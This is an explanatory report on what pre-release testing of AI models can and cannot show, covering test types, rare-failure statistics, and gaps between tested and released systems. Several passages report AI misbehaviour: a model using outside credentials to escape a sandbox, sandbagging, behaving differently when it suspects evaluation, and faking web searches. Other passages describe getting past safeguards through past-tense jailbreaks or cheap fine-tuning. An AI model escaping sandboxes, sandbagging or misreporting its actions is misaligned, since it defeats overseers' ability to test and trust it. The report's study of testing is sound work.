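# Limits of testing AI models before release

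## What is tested before an AI model is released, and what is a pass meant to show?

Pre-deployment testing means all the tests run on an AI model before outside users can access it. This report covers general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which can hold a conversation, write code and carry out tasks on a computer. Developers use the results to decide whether and when to release a model and what restrictions to put on it. Government institutes and independent organisations also run some of the tests.

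These models need testing more than most software does, because no programmer writes their behaviour down in advance. A model learns from examples, and what it learns is spread over billions or trillions of numbers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review that more than 100 experts worked on, notes that researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a particular output. It adds that computer scientists cannot yet reliably quantify the chance of a specific harmful behaviour, something engineers in older safety-critical industries often have to do. So developers mostly find out what a model does by giving it tasks and observing what it does.

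### One model from training to release

Claude Mythos 5.2, which the American company Anthropic released in November 2026, is a recent example of how this goes.

To build a model like this, the developer first pre-trains it on an enormous amount of text and other data, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, the developer refines the model with narrower sets of examples and by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones. According to Bengio and colleagues, developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until the model meets their specifications. A version saved during this process is called a checkpoint. The testers at this stage are mostly the developer's own staff, and the model will probably change again after they test a checkpoint.

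The next stage is internal deployment, when the developer's staff use the model for real work. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that during prerelease testing the model helped the company's engineers finish software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible, and that it designed three working electronic devices from scratch. A product announcement is unlikely to list failures, but this one shows how much real work a model can do inside a company before the public sees it.

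Outside organisations, known as external evaluators, also get access before release. For Mythos 5.2, these were the British government's AI Security Institute, Frontier Design, and METR, which specialises in assessing AI risk, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). They did not necessarily get the finished model. The blogger thezvi points out in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR tested an early version that was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released.

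The US government tests AI models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, five developers, including Anthropic, now let CAISI examine models before release, mainly for risks from hacking and from biological and chemical weapons. This is voluntary, and CAISI has no permanent legal standing. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) adds that the new agreements also allow tests after release. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the White House finalised a voluntary framework in August for testing models' hacking abilities.

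Anthropic then released the model as two products. Claude Fable 5.2 is open to all users, and its filters block most biology research requests and high-risk cybersecurity requests, such as writing code that exploits a security hole. When a filter blocks a request, an older Claude model answers instead. Claude Mythos 5.2 uses the same underlying model with looser safeguards, and organisations have to apply for it. In both cases, people use a deployed system, which includes the model's instructions, tools, filters and serving software as well as the model itself, so testing the model alone is different from testing Fable.

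### Four kinds of test

Many of these tests are evaluations, which are defined sets of tasks or conversations with a rule for scoring what the model does. People run evaluations for quite different purposes.

A capability test measures what a model can do when testers set it up and prompt it to do its best. For instance, METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and estimated that it had an even chance of completing work that takes a person at least 16 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. Testers often switch safeguards off because a refusal would hide the ability they want to measure. CAISI frequently receives models with reduced or removed safeguards for the same reason.

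A propensity test measures how often a model behaves in a certain way under certain conditions. Anthropic put Mythos 5.2 through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed-off computing environment), and the model used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them. This rate doesn't measure the model's ability to get out, which it may well have been able to do far more often.

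Safeguard tests examine the protections on a model, such as refusal training, filters, access limits and monitoring. In early testing across its products, Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocked requests with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1. That figure doesn't show whether more harmful requests got through, which might happen when a filter blocks less. Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones, according to Help Net Security, whose report gives no figure for this.

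Red-teaming is an attempt by people or programs to make a system fail. A red team might, for example, look for "jailbreaks", which are inputs that get a model to ignore its safety restrictions. Red-teamers can change their approach as they learn about the system, which a fixed list of questions doesn't allow. However, this also makes the outcome depend on the team. Bengio and colleagues say that what a red team finds changes significantly with who is on it, what instructions they have, how many rounds of attack they get and which tools the model can use. Some researchers doubt that the results are reproducible at all.

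### What developers do with the results

Developers publish many of their results in a system card, a document that reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards. A card also contains judgements. For example, in the September 2026 card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour (roughly, a model acting against its developer's intentions) as "low rather than very low", citing recent incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the use of such documents as uneven and finds that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

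A safety framework is a developer's written policy on what it must do in response to test results. It usually requires the developer to add certain safeguards or hold a model back if the model reaches a certain level of dangerous capability. Twelve companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025. The frameworks differ in the risks they cover, how they define the thresholds and what happens when a model crosses one. They have some effect on releases. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

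How a score becomes a decision is harder to see. In the biology tests for Mythos 5.2, teams worked on research scenarios with the model's help. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it, and in another, 14 of 16 said the same. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with an earlier model, Opus 5.5. But no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached CB-2, the second of its thresholds for biological risk.

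thezvi agrees with that conclusion but complains that it isn't clear what higher number would have changed it. About a different threshold, which concerns AI speeding up AI research, thezvi thinks that Anthropic got it wrong. METR had just estimated that AI was making AI research inside the company about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly up to 3 times. The estimate was for another internal model, which thezvi considers reasonably close to Mythos 5.2 in capability.

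An outsider can't easily settle a dispute like this. Bengio and colleagues know of no established way to check a developer's decision to accept a risk before release. Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with third-party evaluators, which might help. But Huo (2026) reports in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that many questions remain open about the state of the science and the evaluators' independence.

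### From the test to the world

Testers observe one version of a model in a test setting, on inputs they chose. Whenever developers decide to release a model, they take these observations as evidence of how it will behave when other people use it for their own purposes, which is what a pass is meant to show.

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" to describe how a system's performance on tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in the real world. They describe three main limitations.

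Many benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for comparing models) fail to measure the ability their makers claim. On multiple-choice questions, for example, a model can often reach the right answer by a shortcut, which inflates its score. The score also rises if the questions were in the model's training data, which most developers neither track nor disclose. Scores can also be too low. In experiments, models have done worse in evaluations than in other contexts, which researchers call sandbagging.

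A benchmark score on its own also does not reliably predict how a model will behave in use, even if the benchmark is a decent one. In one study, researchers trained models to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable versions. The study shows that a benchmark can miss a large change in behaviour, but because the researchers changed the models on purpose, it does not show how often this happens with commercial models. In a second study, which covered more than 300,000 real interactions in a medical setting, models with strong benchmark scores still gave some answers that were clinically unsafe or ambiguous.

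Finally, nobody can anticipate every way a model will fail, because people use these systems for too many things. For instance, researchers found that putting a harmful request into the past tense could get it past a model's safety training, which is easy to test for, but only once someone has thought of it.

The review covers research published before December 2025, so the models in it are older than those described above. Anthropic's later results suggest that the gap is still there. Its June 2026 announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, reported a low level of misaligned behaviour for Mythos 5 in an automated assessment, similar to that of an earlier model. In the weakened sandbox, however, Mythos 5 used passwords or files from outside in 39% of scenarios. Both results can be correct, because the June assessment was general and included deception and helping users with misuse,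 while most of the sandbox scenarios could be solved only by escaping. But someone who knew only the June result would have had little reason to expect the sandbox result.

The inference can go wrong at several points. The testers may run too few trials to see a rare failure, or test for the wrong thing. The developer may change the system after the test. The model may detect that it is being tested and change its behaviour. The people who decide on release may misread a result, or understand it and release the model anyway.

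Some conclusions depend much less on this inference. If a tester gets a harmful answer from a model even once, that version can produce it. Likewise, a model that has completed a task can do it. But a model that failed the task might have succeeded with a better prompt or better tools, so it is difficult to prove that a system cannot do something dangerous. Similarly, a red team that finds nothing has not shown that the risk is low, particularly if it had little time or limited access.

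Comparisons between models tested under the same conditions are also fairly reliable. The 39% for Mythos 5 is a poor guide to how often that model would leave a sandbox during an ordinary job, since Anthropic built the scenarios to invite it. But Mythos 5.1 scored 21% on the test and Mythos 5.2 scored 3.1%, and a fall of that size is evidence of a real difference between the versions. That evidence is weaker because Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 also expressed suspicion that they were being evaluated more often than any other recent Claude model, which Anthropic says makes their behaviour in the real world harder to predict.

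A comparison also needs tasks that are hard enough. Only five of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or longer, so METR can still tell that a model is much stronger than the current ones, but not precisely how much stronger.

Tests are also good at catching regressions, which are known problems that come back. Once a developer has a set of cases in which a model misbehaved, it can rerun them on every new version, though this only works for problems that somebody has already found. If a successor to Mythos 5.2 went back to 21% in the weakened sandbox, Anthropic could see that before release.

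## How much does a clean test result say about rare failures?

If a model completes 10,000 test tasks without failing, testers can put an upper limit on its failure rate, but they can't conclude that it never fails. A failure that happens once in 100,000 tasks would probably not have turned up.

### The rule of three

Let p be the chance that the model fails on any one trial. Its chance of passing that trial is 1 − p. If the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the odds on another, its chance of passing n trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. The higher p is, the more surprising a clean run becomes. By convention, statisticians discard every value of p that would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time, so the highest value they keep is the solution of

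(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is roughly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so p, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, is about 3/n. This is called the rule of three.

After 10,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.03%. At 100 million responses a day, that rate would produce 30,000 failures a day. The real number could be far smaller, or zero, but testers can't tell from the clean run alone.

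| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at 100 million responses |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | up to 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | up to 30,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | up to 300 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | up to 10 |

By the same equation, testers need about 30 million trials to have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-10-million failure at least once. Tests of agents are usually far smaller. Anthropic's sandbox test of Mythos 5.2 had a little over 1,800 scenarios, so even if the model had stayed inside the sandbox every time, the result would have been compatible with a true escape rate of one in 600.

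*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) also multiplies a failure rate by the number of queries, and describes the result as a first-order approximation. The result depends on what counts as a failure, so the paper uses three definitions. The narrowest covers only harmful answers, and the widest adds non-refusals and gibberish. Severity also matters, because one useful answer about a biological weapon may be unacceptable even if 30,000 clumsy answers a day are tolerable.

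### When the bound doesn't hold

The rule holds only if the trials are independent. Suppose the 10,000 trials were 100 prompts, each run 100 times. If some prompts are much more dangerous than others, the testers have learned much more about those 100 prompts than about the rest. For the rest, the sample size is closer to 100 than to 10,000, and the model could regularly fail on up to 3% of them.

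Running each prompt only once hides how many prompts can go wrong. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five small open models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave one answer per request, choosing the most likely next word at each step, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. An automated judge decided what was harmful, and with 10,000 answers per request, these percentages would rise even if it very rarely mistook a harmless answer for a harmful one. Still, the results make it hard to treat a single refusal as proof that a prompt is safe.

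The trials also have to be representative. A clean run on 10,000 short English questions gives no bound on the failure rate in long coding sessions or on questions in Portuguese. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe OpenAI's method of replaying real conversations with a new model. This makes the inputs much more realistic, but the researchers still consider traditional tests crucial for rare, severe failures.

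Finally, testers have to notice the failures. If a grader catches only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n, because the model can fail twice as often and still produce the same clean record.

### The argument from software reliability

Engineers faced this problem long before language models, when computers began to control aircraft and nuclear reactors. These computers needed a failure probability of about 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ over a mission of 1 to 10 hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to demonstrate such a low probability by testing.

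If a program fails on each input with a constant probability p, its chance of failing at least once in n inputs is 1 − (1 − p)^n. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing in ten hours runs for an average of 10 billion hours, or more than a million years, before it fails. Testing 10,000 copies at once cuts the expected wait for the first failure to 114 years, and one failure is too few for a good estimate of the failure rate.

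Fixing bugs as they appear doesn't solve this problem. In data from an earlier experiment, removing the first six bugs from one program cut its failure rate per input from 98% to under 0.1%. Butler and Finelli extrapolated that trend and found that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. Finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years, because the bugs that cause frequent failures show up early and the remaining ones hardly ever do.

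Another idea was to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. If three versions each fail independently on one in a million inputs, two will almost never fail together. But in an experiment with 27 versions and a million inputs, the versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Similarly, if an AI model refuses 99.9% of harmful requests and a filter blocks 99.9% of them, the two together may let through more than one in a million, because wording that gets past the model may also get past the filter.

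Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how confident someone should be in a program if all they know is that it has run for t₀ hours without failing. Under their assumptions, the chance that it runs for another t hours without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 and a 10% chance of lasting another 9,000.

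Any confidence beyond what a clean test result supports has to come from other evidence. Littlewood and Strigini considered simple designs, the developer's record with similar products and mathematical proofs. All of these helped, but even together they fell well short of what the most critical systems required. Someone who wants to claim, after 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, that a system will typically run for a million hours before failing must have more or less believed it before the test.

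People have cited Littlewood and Strigini's earlier paper as setting a fixed limit on what testing can show, such as a failure probability of 10⁻⁴. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they deny having set one. The limit depends on the system and on how much evidence people can feasibly collect. They add that cheaper computing has made very long tests feasible, so more of the doubt is now about whether people can trust the test equipment and the judgement of each output.

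### How much of this applies to language models

The same arithmetic applies to AI models, but testing time is a much looser limit because a developer can run thousands of copies of a model at once and doesn't have to wait for an aircraft to fly. Butler and Finelli allowed for such cases, noting that a system receiving one input a month but testable at ten inputs a second would need only 16 days of testing.

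Users run thousands of copies of a model at once, so a test that matched even one day of use would be enormous. A test of 30 million trials would also produce too many outputs for people to check, so a program would have to judge them. If that program wrongly flags one good answer in 10,000, it will raise about 3,000 false alarms, while a failure that occurs once in 10 million trials would account for only about three flags.

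Butler and Finelli's assumption of a constant failure rate is less plausible for AI models than it was for flight software, because people find new uses for a model after release and some deliberately look for prompts that break it. The other kinds of evidence are weaker too, because a language model usually has no specification to prove it correct against and its design is not simple.

In one respect, though, language models are easier to test than older software. A conventional program normally gives the same output for the same input in the same state, and Littlewood and Strigini stress that it can work perfectly on one input and fail without warning on a very similar one. A language model usually picks its words at random, according to probabilities it calculates. If a prompt produces a harmful answer once in 1,000 attempts, testers can measure that risk even when the answer they got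 was fine.

### Forecasting from near misses

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these near misses to predict failures that are unlikely to appear in a small test. They estimate each prompt's elicitation probability, which is the chance that a response to it shows the bad behaviour. Then they look at how the highest of these probabilities grow as the number of prompts increases.

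The method comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Jones and colleagues first convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which spreads out the very small probabilities. Let S(ψ) be the fraction of prompts that score above ψ. For many kinds of distribution, the logarithm of this fraction falls in nearly a straight line once the scores are high enough:

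ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

The method fits the line ln S = aψ + b to the ten highest scores in the test, where ψ is a score and S is the fraction of prompts that score at least that high. To forecast the highest score among n prompts, it sets S to 1/n and solves for ψ, which gives ψ = −(ln n + b)/a.

In a simplified example with two points instead of ten, suppose testers try 1,000 prompts and find that one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has at least 0.1%. The scores are −2.22 and −1.93, so making the prompt ten times rarer raises the score by 0.29. Two more steps of that size give a score of −1.36 for the one-in-100,000 prompt, or a probability of about 2%. If the testers had taken one answer per prompt, they would very likely have seen no failures.

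To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They used small sets of these prompts as the test and larger sets as a simulated deployment, then compared the forecast with the result for the worst prompt in the larger set. In most of the experiments, they measured the probability that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence, which takes much less computation than sampling thousands of answers. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the versions of both before post-training.

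Of the forecasts that extrapolated from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings, some of which used as few as 100 test prompts, the figure was 72%. The average error across all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so the 28% of forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Most of these errors concerned tiny probabilities, however. Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous kind, and these were too low only 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

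The forecasts did better in a smaller experiment that was closer to real use. Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a keyword, and the average forecast error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. The researchers also tested whether any of 100,000 different system prompts would push Claude 3.5 Sonnet towards choices such as seeking power. Those forecasts were also accurate, but the questions were multiple-choice, and a model may behave differently when it can take actions.

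The method assumes that the test prompts and the real ones come from the same distribution. It also needs a test large enough to reach the straight part of the curve. Because it uses only ten points, one unusual prompt can shift the forecast. The simulated deployments were at most 1,000 times larger than the tests. Going from a few thousand prompts to billions means extending the line much further than anyone has checked.

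In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tried the method on real users' prompts that had been marked as toxic. They forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. They show that this can happen when users send a rare type of prompt that the test sample lacks, because the line describes only the other types. Jones and colleagues generated the prompts for each topic from one set of instructions, so their samples were probably less mixed than real traffic. This may be why their forecasts were more often too high.

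No forecaster can recover information that isn't in the sample, so Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead. They fine-tuned models to make the forecasts more accurate, which cut the squared error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial tasks. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) is more cautious about this kind of statistics and proposes checks that an estimate should pass before anyone relies on it. For now, a forecast of high risk is a good reason to investigate a model, but low forecast risk gives little support for releasing one.

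### Testing more where failures are likely

Testers can also get more out of a fixed number of trials by choosing them unevenly and then correcting for the choice.

In stratified sampling, testers divide the inputs into groups and test each group separately. Suppose 1% of messages ask about doses of medicine, and the model gets 2% of those wrong. A random sample of 10,000 messages would include about 100 medicine questions and on average two errors, with a 13.5% chance of no errors. If the testers instead take 5,000 medicine questions and 5,000 other messages, they should find about 100 errors among the medicine questions. Suppose they find exactly 100 there and none elsewhere. The raw error rate is 1%, which is far too high an estimate for real traffic because the testers deliberately picked more risky questions. Weighting each group's error rate by its share of real traffic gives 1% × 2%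 + 99% × 0% = 0.02%.

This is a much better estimate of the medicine errors. But by the rule of three, 5,000 clean results on the other messages still allow a failure rate of up to 0.06%, or about 59,000 failures a day at 100 million messages a day. So stratified sampling helps most when the testers already know which kinds of messages cause failures.

Importance sampling corrects each result separately. Testers draw answers from an altered model that fails more often, and weight each answer by its probability under the real model divided by its probability under the altered one. Suppose a question has two harmful answers, A and B. The real model gives A with probability 0.008% and B with probability 0.002%, so its total risk is 0.01%, or one in 10,000. The altered model gives each of them 10% of the time, so testers can expect about 100 of each in 1,000 draws. Each A has a weight of 0.008%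 / 10% = 0.0008, and each B has a weight of 0.002% / 10% = 0.0002. The weighted total is 100 × 0.0008 + 100 × 0.0002 = 0.1, and dividing by 1,000 draws gives 0.01%, the real model's total risk. With 1,000 draws from the real model, testers would have about a 90% chance of seeing neither answer.

To use this method, testers only need to compute how likely each model was to write the text, so they don't have to know the harmful answers in advance. A developer can compute this, but an outsider who sees only the text can't.

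Angell and colleagues made their altered models by adding a signal to the model's internal calculations that pushes it towards harmful answers. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and they could estimate risks of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. The ordinary estimates used 10,000 samples per question, so the comparison can't confirm much about risks far below one in 10,000. They also found that harmless-looking changes in wording could shift the risk by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate estimate for one prompt is limited evidence about the risk from a reworded version.

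Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared two ways of estimating the probability of a rare output. One searches for inputs that lead to it, and the other extrapolates from the model's internal values. The search did better, and both beat ordinary sampling. But they used small models and a formally defined set of inputs, and nobody has such a definition for what the public will type. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses the same set-up for events with probabilities from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. It also notes that one method based on internal values can give biased results when those values don't follow a normal distribution.

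### Why red-teaming doesn't give a frequency

A red team also looks where failures are likely, but it has no weights to correct for this. If 50 of its 1,000 attacks succeed, the 5% rate applies only to the team's attacks. Estimating the rate for the public would require knowing how often ordinary users write prompts like those, which is usually unknown. Automated auditing, in which one model searches for failures in another, has the same problem.

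Jones and colleagues point out that a search for failures can mislead by finding one so rare that no user would ever meet it, or by missing a common one because it covers the wrong type of input or stops too early. Still, one successful attack proves that the failure exists, however many clean trials came before it.

How often a failure occurs in ordinary conversations may not matter much for deliberate misuse. A prompt that nobody would write by chance in a billion conversations can become common once somebody posts it online. Developers therefore have good reason to fix a working jailbreak without waiting for an estimate of how often it comes up.

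## Why can a released system differ from the one that was tested?

Test results apply only to the system that was tested, no matter how many trials testers run, and the public may use a different one. The testers may have had an earlier version of the model. The company may have since changed the instructions or software around it, and users may have connected it to new tools. Some systems also keep notes from earlier conversations, so they no longer start from the state they were tested in.

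### Another version of the model

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download. Its announcement quoted a score of 1417 on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people compare two anonymous models' answers to a question and vote for the better one. That score ranked second, but it belonged to an "experimental chat version" that Meta had tuned for conversation and did not release. When LMArena added the downloadable model, it ranked 32nd. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the entry to appeal to human voters. Meta's announcement did label the version as experimental, but readers could not tell from this how much its score would differ from the released model's.

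A leaderboard of this kind measures popularity rather than safety. In safety testing, the same mismatch usually arises because outside testers need time and the developer keeps training the model while they work.

Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected companies in April 2026 so that they could find security holes in software, but some of the model's benchmark results came from an earlier version. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* describes an early version from an internal checkpoint and a much stronger one from April, which the companies received. The early version's hacking abilities were very close to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. People who said that Mythos was no great advance on GPT-5.5 may have been right about the early version, but the companies were using the later one.

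METR also based its estimate of at least 16 hours on an early version of the model, which it tested during a limited period in March. The Decoder gives the 95% confidence interval as 8.5 to 55 hours. That interval applies only to the version METR tested, so it doesn't account for any changes Anthropic made afterwards.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested both versions of Claude Mythos on its two cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. The early version completed one of them, "The Last Ones". *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) quotes AISI's May results for the newer checkpoint, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and the other range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10. Cooling Tower simulates an industrial control system, and no previous model, including the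 early Mythos, had completed it, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate of anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The April results alone gave no evidence that the model could complete Cooling Tower.

Shah took the May results as a sign that a model can improve between releases. Epoch AI's account suggests instead that the companies had the stronger version from the start and AISI first tested a weaker one. *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance* also describes a substantial gap between the version AISI originally reviewed and the final one.

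The tested version can also be stronger than the released one, as with the early form of Mythos 5.2 that METR tested under the name "Model 3". According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, Anthropic finished training Model 3 in August or September 2026 and released Mythos 5.2 in November, which left time for further changes. thezvi thinks it plausible that Anthropic deliberately weakened the model to stay below a threshold in its safety framework, but offers no evidence beyond the earlier version being stronger.

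When testing for dangerous capabilities, it is safer to test a version stronger than the released one than a weaker one. If the stronger version can't do something, the released version probably can't either. This doesn't hold for propensities, because further training could make a model worse at research but more willing to deceive people. A developer can check for differences with fairly little work by running a sample of the same tasks on the final model and on the checkpoint the outside testers used. If the results are close, the testers' findings probably still apply.

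Even testers who get the final model may not test the whole product. Outside organisations tested the model that Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 share. But Help Net Security reports that older models answer Fable's blocked requests, with Opus 4.8 handling cybersecurity and Opus 5 handling biology. So on two of the most sensitive subjects, some of the answers Fable's users see come from models those tests didn't cover.

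### Changes by the operator

On 7 July 2025, xAI updated some of the software behind Grok, its chatbot on the social network X. Over the next 16 hours, Grok praised Hitler and made other antisemitic posts. In an apology on 12 July, xAI blamed old instructions that the update had brought back into use. Among other things, they told Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people, and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. When users posted extremist views, Grok joined in. xAI removed the instructions and said the fault was independent of the underlying language model.

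If the company's explanation is right, tests of the model alone could not have predicted Grok's posts, and neither could a test of the complete system on 6 July, because the instructions weren't active then. But blaming a few lines of instructions is less embarrassing for a developer than blaming its model, and another model might have followed the same instructions without praising Hitler. Testers could have checked this by giving several models the instructions and the posts that Grok had answered.

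A system can also change even if nobody changes the model or its instructions. After many users complained that Claude was getting worse, Anthropic traced the problem to three faults in the software and servers that run the model (*A postmortem of three recent issues*, September 2025).

| Fault | Dates in 2025 | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The system sent requests to servers set up for much longer conversations | 5 August to mid-September | Affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first and 16% in the worst hour |
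| A configuration error gave high probabilities to unsuitable words | 25 August to 2 September | Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English questions, and obvious errors in code |
| New code triggered a hidden bug in the software that selects the next word | 25 August to 12 September | The most likely word sometimes dropped out |

While the first fault was active, about 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. The faults overlapped and affected different users on different computer systems, which made the complaints look contradictory. Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations Anthropic's engineers could read. Anthropic said it would start running evaluations continuously on the systems that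 serve real users.

These faults made answers worse rather than dangerous. But a model generates its refusals word by word, just as it generates code, so a similar fault could damage its refusals too.

The environment a model runs in can affect how often it misbehaves. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 respond in OpenAI's test environment to conversations from its own release, and compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in production. The model and the kind of conversation were the same, so any large difference had to come from the environment. Their forecasts, made before seeing the production results, had used conversations with an older model. In the categories where these forecasts were furthest off, the environment was the main reason for the error.

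The worst forecast concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had run a search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the real rate was 35.2. With a perfect copy of the production environment, the largest remaining error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the main problem was a difference in the software that generated the responses, which they have since fixed.

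### What other people add

Without any help from the developer, users can get more out of a model than its testers did. They can write better prompts, connect the model to tools, or build scaffolding, which is software that lets a model work through a long task by planning steps, calling tools and checking results. Some can also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on their own examples.

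Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, tried to measure how much techniques applied after training improve a model. They defined a technique's "compute-equivalent gain" as how many times more computing power a developer would have to use in training to get the same improvement. Suppose a model scores 60% on a benchmark and 70% with a search tool. If a similar model trained with five times as much computing power scores 70% without the tool, the tool has a compute-equivalent gain of five. Most of the techniques they reviewed had a gain of more than five, and some had more than 20. Applying them usually cost less than 1% of the original training cost.

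These factors probably overstate the gain on an average task, because researchers tend to report a technique on the benchmarks where it helps. They are also out of date, because developers now train models to reason step by step and use tools. Some of what users could add in 2023 is already in the model when testers receive it.

The gap between measured and attainable capability remains, and much of it now depends on how long testers let a model work. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing*, from May 2026, tracks the length of hacking tasks that models can complete on their own. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted.

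These tests all had a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task (a token is a word or part of a word). The limit makes models easier to compare, but Shah reports that AISI has used up to 100 million tokens in other experiments and expects a larger budget to improve performance, especially for recent models. On The Last Ones, older models such as GPT-4o stop making progress early, while the newest are still improving steeply after 1 million tokens, according to The Decoder. A limit that barely affects an older model's results can therefore greatly understate what a newer model can do.

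The effect also differs between models of the same generation. R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* lists results from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer. Mythos Preview scored 82.0 under the normal time limit and 92.1 with an extended one, so more than half of its failures disappeared. GPT-5.4 went from 75.1 to 75.3. A tester therefore can't measure the gain on one model and use it to correct another model's score.

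AISI's ranges can underestimate what a model would do with 40 times the budget, but they can also overestimate what it would do against a good security team, because they are easier to attack than many real networks. They have no active defenders and lack some common security tools, and models are not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI said in April that, for these reasons, it could not be sure whether Mythos Preview would be able to attack well-defended systems.

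Fine-tuning can undo safeguards as well as add skills. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo on only 10 harmful examples, at a cost of less than $0.20. Afterwards, the model followed almost any harmful instruction. A developer that offers fine-tuning as a service can at least screen the examples and test the result. Once people have downloaded a model like Llama 4, its developer can't do either. Testing such a model with its refusals intact therefore gives little evidence of what a determined person could get from it.

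### Memory and learning

Most AI models don't learn from their users, because after training the developer freezes the model's weights (the numbers that hold what it has learned) until the next update. But the system around the model can store information between conversations. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations, so two people who type the same question can get different answers from the same model.

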